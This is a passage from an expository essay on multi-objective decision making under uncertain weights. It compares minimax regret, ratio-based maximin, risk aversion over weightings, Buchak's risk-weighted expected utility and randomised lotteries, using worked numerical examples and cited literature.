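| Weights sum to one | 2, 2, 4 | C | 6, 6, 4 | C |

If the second weight is fixed at one, 4-to-1 becomes (4, 1) and 1-to-4 becomes (0.25, 1). The lowest totals mostly come from the weighting with the smaller numbers, so maximin in effect follows 1-to-4 and picks B. Minimax regret follows 4-to-1 and picks A, because the largest regrets come from the weighting with the larger numbers. Both rules pick C only if the weights sum to one. An agent that uses worst-case reasoning to avoid assigning probabilities must still decide how much is at stake under each weighting.

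Wilson notes that one could standardise the objectives first, but someone would have to choose how to do so, which data to use and which outliers to leave out. Wilson concludes that the foundations of the method are "weaker than might have been assumed" and compares the problem to choosing a prior probability with little information. Wilson suggests considering a range of reasonable scales and calculating how high and how low each option's largest regret can go.

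More information about preferences also helps. Wilson proves that if no weight varies by more than, say, 10% across the admissible weightings, then changing units cannot alter the ratio between two options' largest regrets by more than 10%. But an agent with such a narrow range has little use for a worst-case rule. On the basic menu, its range could not include both 0.4 and 0.6, so it would choose A or B anyway.

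### Ratios instead of differences

Dividing by the best available total, instead of subtracting from it, removes the dependence on units. Weber (2025), in *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions*, computes the share of the best available total that each option achieves under each weighting, and picks the option whose lowest share is highest. If two options tie, a Pareto-optimal one takes precedence over one it dominates. The scale of a weighting no longer matters, because it multiplies the option's total and the best total equally. With weightings of 4-to-1 and 1-to-4, C always achieves at least half of the best total, while A and B can fall to a quarter, whichever convention the agent uses. In Wilson's example, (20, 2) achieves at least 58% and (44, 1) at least 50%, in either euros or cents.

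Weber assumes that no score is negative and proves that, when every weighting is admissible, the lowest share is simply the option's lowest ratio of a score to the best score on that objective:

$$\min_{\mathbf{w}}\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{f}(x)}{\max_y \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{f}(y)} = \min_i \frac{f_i(x)}{\max_y f_i(y)}.$$

The proof shows that an option's share of the best total under a mixture of two weightings is never below the smaller of its shares under the two. Suppose an option achieves at least 40% of the best total under each weighting. Under an equal mixture, its total is the average of its two totals, which is at least 40% of the average of the two best totals. The best total under the mixture cannot exceed that average, because a single option has to do well under both weightings. The option's share is therefore at least 40%. Any weighting is a mixture of the corners, which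 each put all the weight on one objective, so an option's lowest share must be at a corner. For C it is 4/10, so C always achieves at least 40% of the best total, while A and B may achieve nothing.

One of Weber's examples has a gap like the one on the basic menu. The agent can choose any point with a first score $x_1$ between 0 and 1 and a second score of up to $2+\sqrt{1-x_1}$, or the separate point (3, 0.5). The best score on each objective is 3. The rule selects (1, 2), which guarantees a third of the best total, compared with a sixth for (3, 0.5) and nothing for (0, 3). This choice is unsupported because it needs a first weight of at least 0.5 to match (0, 3) and at most 0.43 to match (3, 0.5).

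Weber also derives a "robust" weighting from each choice by making each weight inversely proportional to the chosen option's score on that objective, and describes it as the weighting that best justifies the choice. For (1, 2) the weighting is (2/3, 1/3), which gives (1, 2) a total of 1.33 and (3, 0.5) a total of 2.17. The two objectives contribute equally to the total for (1, 2), but that option is not the best under this weighting or any other.

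Another of Weber's examples compares the rules on five options with three objectives.

| Option | Scores | Average score | Lowest score | Largest regret | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (24, 20, 16) | 20 | 16 | 44 | 0.267 |
| 2 | (7, 6, 32) | 15 | 6 | 28 | 0.273 |
| 3 | (1, 2, 60) | 21 | 1 | 23 | 0.042 |
| 4 | (22, 22, 16) | 20 | 16 | 44 | 0.267 |
| 5 | (12, 6, 36) | 18 | 6 | 24 | 0.273 |

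Equal weights and minimax regret both select option 3, even though it scores only 1 and 2 on two of the objectives. Maximin is indifferent between options 1 and 4. Weber's rule selects option 5, which dominates option 2. Option 5 is unsupported, since an equal average of options 1 and 3 would score (12.5, 11, 38) and beat it on every objective. When Weber multiplies the scores on the three objectives by 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the ratios stay the same, but equal weights switch to option 4, maximin switches to option 5, and option 3's maximum regret goes from the lowest of all the options to the highest.

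Option 5's win is stable but narrow, at 0.273 to option 1's 0.267. Option 1 has twice option 5's first score and more than three times its second, but it loses because this rule, like maximin, counts only each option's weakest ratio.

The ratios also depend on where each objective's zero is. If we add 20 to every first score on the basic menu, the options become A (30, 0), B (20, 10) and C (24, 4). B now always achieves at least two thirds of the best total, while C can fall to 40%, so the rule switches to B. Weber recommends such shifts when some scores are negative. They don't change which option is best under each weighting, but they can change which has the best ratio. Ratios make sense for profits or lives saved, which have a natural zero, but less sense for something like reputation, whose zero is usually a convention. Regret, unlike the ratios, is unaffected by moving the zero but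 changes with the units.

Weber's rule also depends on the menu, because the best scores come from it. If we add (2, 7) to the basic menu, C still wins, with a lowest ratio of 0.4 against 0.2 for (2, 7). If we also add (1, 40), C's lowest ratio falls to 0.1 and that of (2, 7) falls to 0.175, so (2, 7) wins. The added option (1, 40) does not win, because its own lowest ratio is 0.1.

### How the weights return as scales

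When every weighting is admissible, Weber's rule is the same as dividing each objective's scores by the best score on that objective and then applying maximin. For any Pareto-optimal option whose scores are all positive, some choice of divisors makes maximin select it.

To see this, divide each objective's scores by the target option's score on that objective, so that the target scores (1, 1). Another option can do at least as well under maximin only if both of its rescaled scores are at least 1. It would then match or beat the target on both objectives, which is impossible for a Pareto-optimal target unless the two have identical scores. The same argument works for any number of objectives.

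Plain maximin's choice can depend on the units of the scores. From the menu (10, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 10), it selects (4, 4). If we divide the first scores by 10, the options become (1, 1), (0.4, 4) and (0.1, 10), and it selects the first. If we divide the second scores by 10 instead, it selects the third. On the basic menu, C beats A and B in any units, because A and B each have a score of zero and rescaling cannot raise it.

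*Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* (Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora, 2023) uses the corresponding method for costs, which multiplies each cost by a weight and minimises the largest product. The method can reach every Pareto-optimal plan, including the unsupported ones. In one example, a robot must get past two obstacles, and the objectives are a short path and a safe distance. The weighted sum finds only a few of the good compromises, however finely one adjusts the weights, and the weighted maximum finds the rest.

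This flexibility has two drawbacks. First, several plans may tie on their largest weighted cost even though one dominates another, so Wilde and colleagues break ties by adding a very small multiple of the sum of the costs. Second, the calculation can be much harder. Finding the path through a network with the lowest weighted sum of costs is a standard shortest-path problem, but they prove that finding the path with the lowest weighted maximum is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

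A rule that can select almost any Pareto-optimal option does not determine which one to select. Dividing the first objective's scores by 10 makes ten points on it count as much as one point on the second, which is the kind of judgement the agent was unsure about. Leaving the scores alone is also a judgement. If the units of the second objective are so large that its scores are always below those of the first, maximin over all weightings ignores the first objective unless there is a tie. Puppe and Schlag found a related problem in the standard argument for maximin, which relies on conditions that John Milnor published in 1954. If payoffs in some situations are always lower than in all the others, a rule that ignores those situations also satisfies Milnor's conditions.

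Weber writes that the method can remove the subjectivity of choosing weights. It replaces a personal choice with a calculation from the menu, but the calculation assumes that achieving 40% of the best available score is equally bad on every objective. Suppose the most money any option saves is ten cents, and the most lives any option saves is ten. Saving four cents and saving four lives then both count as 0.4. An agent that finds this absurd knows something about the weights, so it should remove some weightings from the admissible set.

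Sometimes the facts determine what to divide each objective by. The expedition's food and water can each be divided by the amount used per day, and maximin then picks the supplies that last longest. No similar fact applies to the price and speed of a food delivery, so whoever sets the scales also decides how much each objective counts.

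## Risk aversion about the weights

*Risk aversion about the weights* is a preference for a sure total over an uncertain one with the same average, where the uncertainty comes from the weights. For example, an agent with this preference would rather have a sure total of 5 than an even chance of 10 or 0. Such an agent can be cautious and still use its probabilities for the weightings, which maximin and minimax regret ignore.

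The usual way to express it is to pass each total through a *concave* function before averaging. The graph of such a function bends downwards, so each extra point adds less than the one before. If the function is $\varphi$ and the candidate weightings $\mathbf{w}_1, \dots, \mathbf{w}_n$ have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the agent picks the option with the highest

$$p_1\,\varphi(\mathbf{w}_1\cdot\mathbf{f}(x)) + \dots + p_n\,\varphi(\mathbf{w}_n\cdot\mathbf{f}(x)).$$

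The earlier derivation factored $\mathbf{f}(x)$ out of the sum, which left the mean weighting. That step works if $\varphi$ is a straight line. If $\varphi$ is curved, the agent has to transform each total separately, so the spread of the weightings also matters.

Suppose every value of $w$, the weight on the first objective, is equally likely. A's total can be anywhere from 0 to 10, and C's is always 4. If $\varphi$ is the square root, A averages 2.11 and C gets 2.00, so A still wins (B ties with A throughout this example). If $\varphi$ is the natural logarithm, A averages 1.30 and C gets 1.39, so C wins.

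These figures are easier to compare as *sure equivalents*. An option's sure equivalent is the sure total that the agent would find as good as the option's uncertain one. A's sure equivalent is 4.44 under the square root and 3.68 under the logarithm. The next table gives it for four sets of beliefs, all with a mean weighting of (0.5, 0.5). C is worth 4 in every case.

| Beliefs about $w$ | Plain average | Square root | Logarithm |
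|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | 5 | 4.44 | 3.68 |
| 0.1 or 0.9, equally likely | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |

An agent that takes a plain average makes the same choice in every row. An agent that uses the logarithm picks A in the top row and C in the others.

The square root and the logarithm belong to a family with *constant relative risk aversion*, which means that multiplying every total by the same number never changes the choice. The family is

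$$\varphi(t) = \frac{t^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma},$$

with the logarithm filling the gap at $\gamma = 1$. The square root corresponds to $\gamma = 0.5$. When every $w$ is equally likely, A's sure equivalent is $10(2-\gamma)^{-1/(1-\gamma)}$, which falls to 4 when $\gamma$ is about 0.81. Above that, C wins. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, the rule approaches maximin over weights.

### A single function, but not a linear one

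When the total varies little, the sure equivalent is roughly the average total minus a penalty proportional to the total's variance. With two objectives and weights that sum to one, that variance is $(x-y)^2$ times the variance of $w$, where $x$ and $y$ are the option's scores. An option with equal scores, such as C or D (6, 6), has no penalty because its total is the same for any weights.

The uncertainty still reduces to a single function of the scores. With the logarithm and every $w$ equally likely, the agent ranks options with unequal scores by

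$$\frac{x\ln x - y\ln y}{x-y} - 1,$$

and an option with both scores equal to $x$ gets $\ln x$. This formula contains no weights or probabilities, but it isn't a weighted sum, so it can put an unsupported option first.

Because the agent has one fixed function, adding an option never changes how it ranks the others. Adding option E (-20, 15) changed the choice from C to B under minimax regret, but it has no such effect here. However, the square root and the logarithm can't be used with E, because its total can be negative. An exponential function, $\varphi(t) = -e^{-\alpha t}$, is defined for negative totals, and with it C beats A and B if $\alpha$ is above about 0.25.

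A guaranteed bonus can still change the choice. An extra 10 points on the first objective switches it from C to B, as it did under maximin. The switch makes more sense under the logarithm because the bonus's value is uncertain, and B's points on the second objective offset that uncertainty.

With averaging, when 4-to-1 and 1-to-4 were equally likely, the choice between A and B depended on how the agent scaled each weighting. The logarithm also removes this problem, because multiplying a weighting by $\lambda$ adds $\ln\lambda$ to every option's value under that weighting, which cannot change the ranking. With the logarithm, A, B and C tie under all three conventions considered earlier, and C would win under all three if it were (4.1, 4.1).

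The drawback is that the logarithm depends on where zero is. If we add 10 to every score and treat every $w$ as equally likely, A becomes (20, 10), with a sure equivalent of 14.7, and beats C, which becomes (14, 14). This shift doesn't affect the exponential, but the scale of the scores does. Weber's ratios and regret differ in the same way, and an agent that uses the logarithm, like one that uses Weber's ratios, needs scores with a natural zero.

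An agent may also be unsure how risk-averse to be. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) describes related work on preference robust optimization, in which Hu and Mehrotra maximise the worst case over a set of risk-averse utility functions. If an agent compares sure equivalents, maximising the worst case amounts to using the most risk-averse function in the set.

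### Averaging over the worst share of beliefs

An agent can also be cautious by averaging only the lowest of the unadjusted totals. Over the worst half of the agent's beliefs, A's total ranges from 0 to 5 and averages 2.5. In general, A's average over the worst share $s$ is $5s$, so the agent chooses C if $s$ is below 80%.

In finance, this average is called *conditional value at risk*. The simpler *value at risk* is the total that an option reaches with a chosen probability. For A, that is 0.5 at a probability of 95%, while the average over the worst 5% is 0.25. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) prefer the average because value at risk does not reflect how bad the remaining cases are and is much harder to optimise.

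Like Ramachandran and Amir's, their agent learns probabilities for many reward functions from demonstrations. Each reward function is a weighted sum of features of the situation. A user chooses how to blend the average reward with the average over the worst cases. They argue that the blend should depend on the stakes. A self-driving car that detects an unfamiliar object should treat it as a hazard, but an unfamiliar floor pattern poses less risk to a vacuuming robot. If the car considered only the worst cases, it might never merge onto a busy highway. In their experiments, the method achieved better average reward and robustness than existing alternatives.

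On the basic menu, an even blend of the full average and the average of the worst 5% gives A a value of about 2.6, well below C. A matches C only when the full average makes up about 79% of the blend. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) shows that the same approach works with the entropic risk measure, which corresponds to the exponential function above. Unlike the tail average, this measure is smooth, which makes it easier to optimise.

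The 80% threshold connects this rule to maximin. The average over the worst share $s$ is the lowest expected total the agent could get by changing its probabilities for the weightings, if no weighting can become more than $1/s$ times as likely as before. If every $w$ is equally likely at first, these changes can move the mean of $w$ anywhere from $s/2$ to $1-s/2$. At 80%, that range is 0.4 to 0.6, the same range that C needed under maximin. An agent with probabilities can therefore use a tail average to set the range of weightings it guards against, but it still has to choose the share.

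### Weightings as probability distributions

Non-negative weights that sum to one have the same form as the probabilities of a set of outcomes. This lets us borrow results from the theory of ambiguity, in which the probabilities themselves are uncertain.

Suppose an urn contains red and black balls and $w$ is the fraction that are red. A bet on red that pays $10 has an expected payoff of $10w$, the same as A's total. A bet on black corresponds to B, and a sure $4 corresponds to C. In an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, most people prefer betting on an urn they know is half red to betting on one with unknown proportions, whichever colour wins. An agent that uses the logarithm as described above has the same preference. It values a bet on the known urn at $5 and a bet on the unknown one at $3.68, so it would choose the sure $4 over the second bet but not the first.

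Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, give the standard theory of such agents. An agent has a *second-order belief* $\mu$, which assigns probabilities to the possible probability distributions $\pi$. It values an act $f$ at

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\varphi\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[u(f)]\big)\big],$$

where $u$ is its ordinary utility function. If states become objectives and distributions become weightings, the inner average is the weighted total and the whole formula is the rule in this section.

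Klibanoff and colleagues derive the formula from three assumptions. The agent maximises expected utility when it knows the probabilities, which determines $u$. It also maximises expected utility when it bets on which distribution is correct, which determines $\mu$ and a second utility function $v$. Finally, the two kinds of preference must be consistent with each other. The function $\varphi$ converts $u$ into $v$, and it is concave if the agent is more averse to uncertainty about the distribution than to known risks. If $\varphi$ is linear, only the average distribution matters, as in the result about the mean weighting. Kyoungwon Seo derived the same formula in 2009 from different assumptions, under which an agent averse to ambiguity also treats a two-stage lottery differently from a one-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities.

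One advantage of the theory is that it separates an agent's beliefs, represented by $\mu$, from its caution, represented by $\varphi$. Under maximin, an agent that considers a wider set of weightings than another could know less or be more cautious, and its choices may not show which.

Nau (2001), in *Uncertainty Aversion With Second-Order Probabilities and Utilities*, comes closer to modelling uncertainty about weights, because the agent may be unsure of its utilities as well as its probabilities. Nau shows that if the second-order utility function matches the first-order one, the uncertainty "can be integrated out" and the agent maximises ordinary expected utility. Otherwise, the agent can make choices that no single utility function would produce.

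Nau's example is the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, but no utility function gives both preferences. Nau imagines a person who is unsure how risk-averse their own utility function is and considers two possibilities equally likely. The first gamble is as good as a sure $0.46 million under one and $1.08 million under the other. Someone who averages these figures gets $0.77 million and takes the sure million. By the same calculation, the 10% chance of $5 million is worth $58,000 and the 11% chance of $1 million is worth $42,000, so they prefer the 10% chance of $5 million.

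The parallel between weightings and probabilities is incomplete. Someone who bets on red wins everything or nothing, because only one ball is drawn from the urn, but an option achieves its scores on both objectives. Preferring equal scores therefore protects the agent only from being wrong about the weights, whereas with the urn it would protect the agent from an unlucky draw. Probabilities must also sum to one, but weights need not, so the problem of scale does not arise with the urn.

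The assumption about bets is also harder to apply to weights. Klibanoff and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no way to check which distribution is correct, and suggest using bets on observable events instead, such as which of several experts turns out to be best informed. This could work if the weights are another person's preferences and that person can eventually reveal them. If the agent is unsure of its own basic values, it is hard to think of an event that would settle the bet.

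### Does this count risk aversion twice?

The main objection to the concave function is that the totals may already include the agent's attitude to risk. A *von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. If the totals are utilities of this kind, the agent considers an outcome with a total of 5 as good as an even chance of a 10 or a 0. Any dislike of risk has therefore already affected which outcome gets the 5.

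Now suppose (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely to be the correct weighting. A then has an even chance of being worth 10 or 0, which the agent values at 2.5 using the square root. The agent therefore values the same odds and stakes at 5 in one case and 2.5 in the other. According to the objection, it has counted its risk aversion twice.

A follower of Klibanoff and colleagues can reply that the two cases differ because the agent is separately, and more strongly, averse to uncertainty about the weights. Klibanoff and colleagues give a similar reason for caution about probabilities. A person's best guess that an expert has a 20% chance of being right is less well informed than the knowledge that a lottery ticket has a 20% chance of winning. Guesses about weights can be just as poorly informed. But this justifies more caution only if a poorly supported probability should count for less than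 a well supported one of the same size, which defenders of expected utility deny.

Another reply is that the totals need not be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Dyer and Sarin, 1982) distinguishes utility under risk from *strength of preference*, which is how much more a person wants one outcome than another. In its example, someone is indifferent between three oranges for sure and an even chance of eight or none. The gamble averages four oranges, so this person is risk-averse by the usual definition. But if going from none to three is as big an improvement for them as going from three to eight, they are getting less out of each extra orange and are neutral toward risk itself.

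Dyer and Sarin write $v$ for strength of preference and $u$ for utility under risk. They call a person *relatively risk-averse* if $u$ is a concave function of $v$. A person can be averse to risk in oranges or money without being relatively risk-averse, and vice versa. Someone who values gambles at their average payout, even though each extra dollar matters less to them, must be relatively risk-seeking.

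If the objective vectors and weightings measure strength of preference, the totals leave out the agent's attitude to risk, and $\varphi$ adds it. The agent is then an ordinary maximiser of expected utility. Each candidate weighting gives an option a utility of $\varphi(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{f}(x))$, which is not linear in the scores. An agent who chooses C therefore rejects the premise that every candidate is linear, but keeps the rule of maximising an expected value.

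This reply commits the agent to using the same function for ordinary gambles. Suppose the agent is certain that the weights are (0.5, 0.5), and an option will yield (8, 8) or (0, 0) with equal chance. An agent that uses the square root has to treat this gamble as no better than a sure (2, 2). Someone who would value the gamble at its expected value of 4, but wants the square root for uncertainty about the weights, has to argue instead that the two kinds of uncertainty differ.

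It also suggests a way to find $\varphi$. Dyer and Sarin conjecture that a person's relative attitude to risk is the same for every objective. If so, an analyst could measure it by asking about gambles on one familiar objective, such as cost, and apply the result to the others. When different experts assess different objectives, they recommend asking the experts only for strengths of preference, then applying a single attitude to risk set by the group or the decision maker. Otherwise the assessment may mix several experts' attitudes to risk.

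The reply relies on strength of preference, which is hard to measure. Asking about lotteries assumes the answer, and asking what people would pay adds money as another objective. That leaves introspection, which nobody can check by watching what people choose. The economist John Harsanyi argued that preferences between lotteries should depend only on how strongly a person prefers the outcomes. If he is right, $\varphi$ must be linear, and C loses again. The charge of double counting is therefore decisive against an agent whose scores came from choices between lotteries and who sees no difference between the two kinds of uncertainty. Other agents can answer it, but only by relying on a judgement that their choices alone cannot confirm.

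### Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak attributes risk aversion to how people treat probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy motivates the idea with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to an even chance of two cups or none. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but cares more about being sure of one. Expected utility theory has to give both drinkers the same kind of utility function, in which the second cup adds less than the first, although only the drinker who cannot tolerate a second cup values coffee that way.

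It also gives strange results for small gambles. According to a theorem by Matthew Rabin, a person who at any level of wealth would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount at all.

In Buchak's theory, the agent starts with the lowest total an option could have. It then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function $r$ of the probability of getting at least that much. If the possible totals are $t_1 \le \dots \le t_n$, the value is

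$$t_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(\text{total} \ge t_i)\big)\,(t_i - t_{i-1}).$$

With $r(p) = p$ this is the ordinary average. A convex $r$, such as $p^2$, gives less weight to improvements that the agent may not get. If $w$ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, A is worth at least 1 and has an even chance of 8 more, so its value with $r(p) = p^2$ is $1 + 0.5^2 × 8 = 3$. If every $w$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, A is worth 3.33. C is worth 4 in both cases, so the agent chooses C. The tail average is a special case in which $r$ gives the best outcomes no weight.

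This avoids double counting as long as the totals measure only how much the agent values what it gets. The standard objection is that the theory violates the *sure-thing principle*, under which, if two options have the same result in some event, the choice between them should depend only on their results if that event doesn't occur.

Take the basic menu without B, and suppose the agent gives a probability of 60% to $w = 0.4$, 30% to $w = 1$ and 10% to $w = 0$. A's total is then 4, 10 or 0, and with $r(p) = p^2$ A's value is 0.81 × 4 + 0.09 × 6 = 3.78, so the agent prefers C. Now suppose the agent can first find out whether $w$ is 0.4. If it is, A and C are equally good. If not, A has a 75% chance of 10, which is worth about 5.6, and the agent prefers A. So A is at least as good as C whatever the agent learns.

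An agent that foresees this would give up as much as 0.22 points to avoid learning about the weights, though it would do better to accept the information and choose C anyway. The tail average has the same problem. When the average is taken over the worst 70% of beliefs, A is worth 3.43 before the agent learns anything and 6.43 after it learns that $w$ is not 0.4. The concave function does not have this problem when only the weights are uncertain. It is applied to each weighting separately and the results are then averaged, so free information cannot make the agent expect to do worse by its own measure.

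In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak offers two answers. A *resolute* agent settles on a plan and keeps to it, so it can accept the information and still choose C. A *sophisticated* agent treats its future choices as fixed and knows that it would choose A after learning the information, so the better plan is not available to it. The philosopher Rachael Briggs objects that the plan is available, since the agent can carry out every step. Buchak replies that the objection assumes a single agent that controls its choices over time, and that such an agent has every reason to be resolute.

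In a 2015 review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality*, Briggs suggests that the book's theory might supplement expected utility instead of replacing it. For uncertain weights, the resolute answer is the more convincing of the two. An organisation can commit to C in advance and publish its reasons. But it would then have to keep to C after learning that A is better by its own standards, which could be awkward to explain to the people it serves.

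Pettigrew (2015) argues in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* that orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. Pettigrew redescribes outcomes so that winning 10 in a risky gamble counts as a different outcome from getting 10 for sure. Buchak objects that the resulting utilities make little sense. In one example, outcomes originally worth 3, 5 and 6 get new utilities of 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, so the best outcome ranks last. Subtracting 3 from each of the original numbers, which should make no difference, changes the order of the new utilities.

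Pettigrew also treats the value an agent gives an option as an estimate of what the option will turn out to be worth. Buchak illustrates the argument with a bet on heads and a bet on tails, each paying 100 or nothing. An agent that maximises expected utility assigns each bet a value of 50, while one with $r(p) = p^2$ assigns each a value of 25. However the coin lands, the squared errors add up to 5,000 for the first agent and 6,250 for the second. Buchak replies that these values are for ranking options, not for predicting results. The same distinction applies to uncertain weights. An agent asked for its best estimate of A's true total should say 5, even if it then chooses C.

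## What changes when options can be mixed or choices repeat

The cautious agents that chose C had three options, but an agent can nearly always create a fourth by tossing a fair coin and taking A on heads and B on tails. This lottery yields (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability, so its *expected vector*, the average of the objective vectors it might yield, is (5, 5). That beats C (4, 4) by a point on each objective. More generally, taking A with probability $p$ and B otherwise gives an expected vector of $(10p,\ 10(1-p))$, which beats C on both objectives whenever $p$ is between 0.4 and 0.6.

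The coin strengthens an earlier argument against C. Before, a critic with no view about the weights could say that some option was better than C under the true weights, but not which one. Now the critic can name the coin, whose expected total is 5 under every weighting. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, studies agents that rank one lottery above another only if every utility function in some set agrees. Such an agent may be unable to rank A, B and C against each other and still rank an equal mix of A and B above C. Evren discusses a standard of rational choice that rules out C here, even if the mix is not available.

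Lotteries also make the points between options achievable, since the expected vector moves along the straight segment from B to A as $p$ goes from 0 to 1. With any finite menu and two objectives, the achievable expected vectors form a solid polygon with no dents, and every Pareto-optimal expected vector is supported. This is because the agent cannot achieve any vector that beats a Pareto-optimal one on both objectives. The region of these better vectors has no dents either, so a straight line through the Pareto-optimal vector separates it from the polygon. The line cannot slope upwards, because it would then cut into the region of better vectors. It therefore corresponds to a weighting with no negative weights, and no achievable vector has a higher total under that weighting than the Pareto-optimal one.

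Che, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, examine when the weights can all be strictly positive, which ensures that no dominated point maximises the weighted sum. If the set of achievable vectors has flat sides, as it does with a finite menu and lotteries, strictly positive weights are enough to reach every Pareto-optimal point. If the set has a curved edge, some Pareto-optimal points may maximise the weighted sum only when one weight is zero. To reach these points, they maximise in rounds. Each round breaks the ties left by the previous one, and the last round uses only positive weights.

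### The least favourable weighting

Allowing lotteries changes the best choice under maximin over weights from C, which guarantees a total of 4, to the coin, which guarantees an expected total of 5. No lottery guarantees more than 5. If the agent takes A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$, its expected scores are $10a+4c$ and $10b+4c$. The smaller of these cannot exceed their average, $5(a+b)+4c$, which is at most 5.

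The *minimax theorem* generalises this result. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) states it for a game in which one player picks a row of a table, the other picks a column, and both may randomise. Here the agent picks an option and an imaginary opponent picks the weights. If $q$ stands for a lottery, $\mathbf{f}(q)$ for its expected vector and $x$ for a single option, then

$$\max_{q}\ \min_{\mathbf{w}}\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{f}(q) \;=\; \min_{\mathbf{w}}\ \max_{x}\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{f}(x).$$

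The left side is the best guarantee that any lottery offers. The right side is the best available total under the least favourable weighting. On the basic menu, that weighting is (0.5, 0.5) and both sides equal 5. Without lotteries, the left side would be 4, because C would offer the best guarantee, and the right side would still be 5.

The maximin lottery is therefore also the best choice under the least favourable weighting. The coin is worth at least 5 under every weighting, including (0.5, 0.5), and nothing is worth more than 5 under that weighting. The same reasoning applies to any menu, so once the agent can use lotteries and judges them by their expected scores, worst-case choice also amounts to maximising one linear weighting.

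However, this weighting depends on the menu rather than on the agent's beliefs. Suppose A improves to (30, 0). The maximin agent then takes A with probability 0.25 and B otherwise, for an expected vector of (7.5, 7.5), and the least favourable weighting becomes (0.25, 0.75). The first weight has halved because points on the first objective are easier to get, although the agent has learned nothing about how much each objective matters. An agent that averages would need new evidence about the weights to change them. If it thought the first objective probably mattered more, with a mean weight of 0.7, it would choose A from the basic menu. A maximin agent that regarded every weighting as admissible would still toss the coin.

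Beliefs do matter if they rule out some weightings. If the agent is sure that $w$, the weight on the first objective, is between 0.7 and 0.9, the least favourable weighting is (0.7, 0.3) and the agent chooses A. If the agent believes only (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are possible, the opponent does best by choosing between them with equal probability. The least favourable weighting is then their average, (0.5, 0.5), which the agent considers impossible.

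Knowing the least favourable weighting is not enough to find the maximin lottery. Park, Byeon and colleagues show this in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with actions that yield (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), a scaled-down version of the basic menu. Their method correctly finds weights of one half each, but under those weights the first two actions tie with every lottery over them. A program that maximises the weighted total may therefore always take the first action, which yields 0 on the second objective. They break the tie by adding a small bonus for randomness. On the basic menu, a bonus of a quarter of the lottery's entropy (a measure of how random it is) would lead the agent to take A and B about 49.5% of the time each and C about 1%. As the bonus shrinks to zero, the lottery approaches a fair coin flip between A and B.

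The coin also does better than C by minimax regret, because its largest regret is 5 and C's is 6. Adding option E (-20, 15) still changes the choice, but more gradually. The agent raises the probability of B from 50% to 75% instead of switching from C to B. The new mix reduces its largest regret to 7.5.

### Judging before or after the toss

These results all treat the coin flip as if it yielded (5, 5), but it always yields either A or B. An agent that scores the result after the coin lands reaches a different conclusion. The average logarithm in the next table assumes that every $w$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

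| Measure | C | Coin, judged before the toss | Coin, judged after the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Lowest total | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Average logarithm of the total | 1.39 | 1.61 | 1.30 |

Whether the coin is judged before or after the toss makes no difference to an agent that maximises the average total, which never chose C anyway. Under the cautious rules, the coin beats C if it is judged before the toss. If it is judged afterwards, its lowest total is 0 and its average logarithm is no better than A's, so C is still chosen.

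*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* gives an example of the same reversal, comparing two policies under a non-linear score. One policy averages 1.5 points a step on each objective, and the other averages 1. The first policy wins if the agent scores the averages, but it gets zero on every run if the agent scores each run separately.

Whether C is a reasonable choice therefore depends largely on when the agent should judge a lottery. One can argue for judging it before the toss by asking what the agent would want if it knew the weights. Suppose it is choosing for someone whose priorities it doesn't know, and that person values gambles at their expected total. If the person's weighting is (0.9, 0.1), the coin is worth 9 or 1 to them, which averages 5. If it is (0.1, 0.9), the average is again 5. C is worth 4 either way, so an agent that insists on C gives this person something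 they would turn down whichever priorities they have.

The case for judging afterwards starts from what the agent ends up with. Suppose it uses the logarithm and the coin lands heads. The agent now holds A and knows no more about the weights than before. By its own rule, A is as good as a sure 3.68 and C is worth 4, so it would rather have C. The same would be true if the coin had landed tails. If C is still available, the agent will switch to it whichever way the coin lands, so it had no reason to toss the coin.

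Each side relies on a dominance principle. One side argues that the coin flip is better than C under every weighting, and the other that C is better than either outcome of the flip. Both principles sound compelling, and they conflict only because the agent ranks C above A and B. Someone who thinks that ranking is a mistake can accept both principles.

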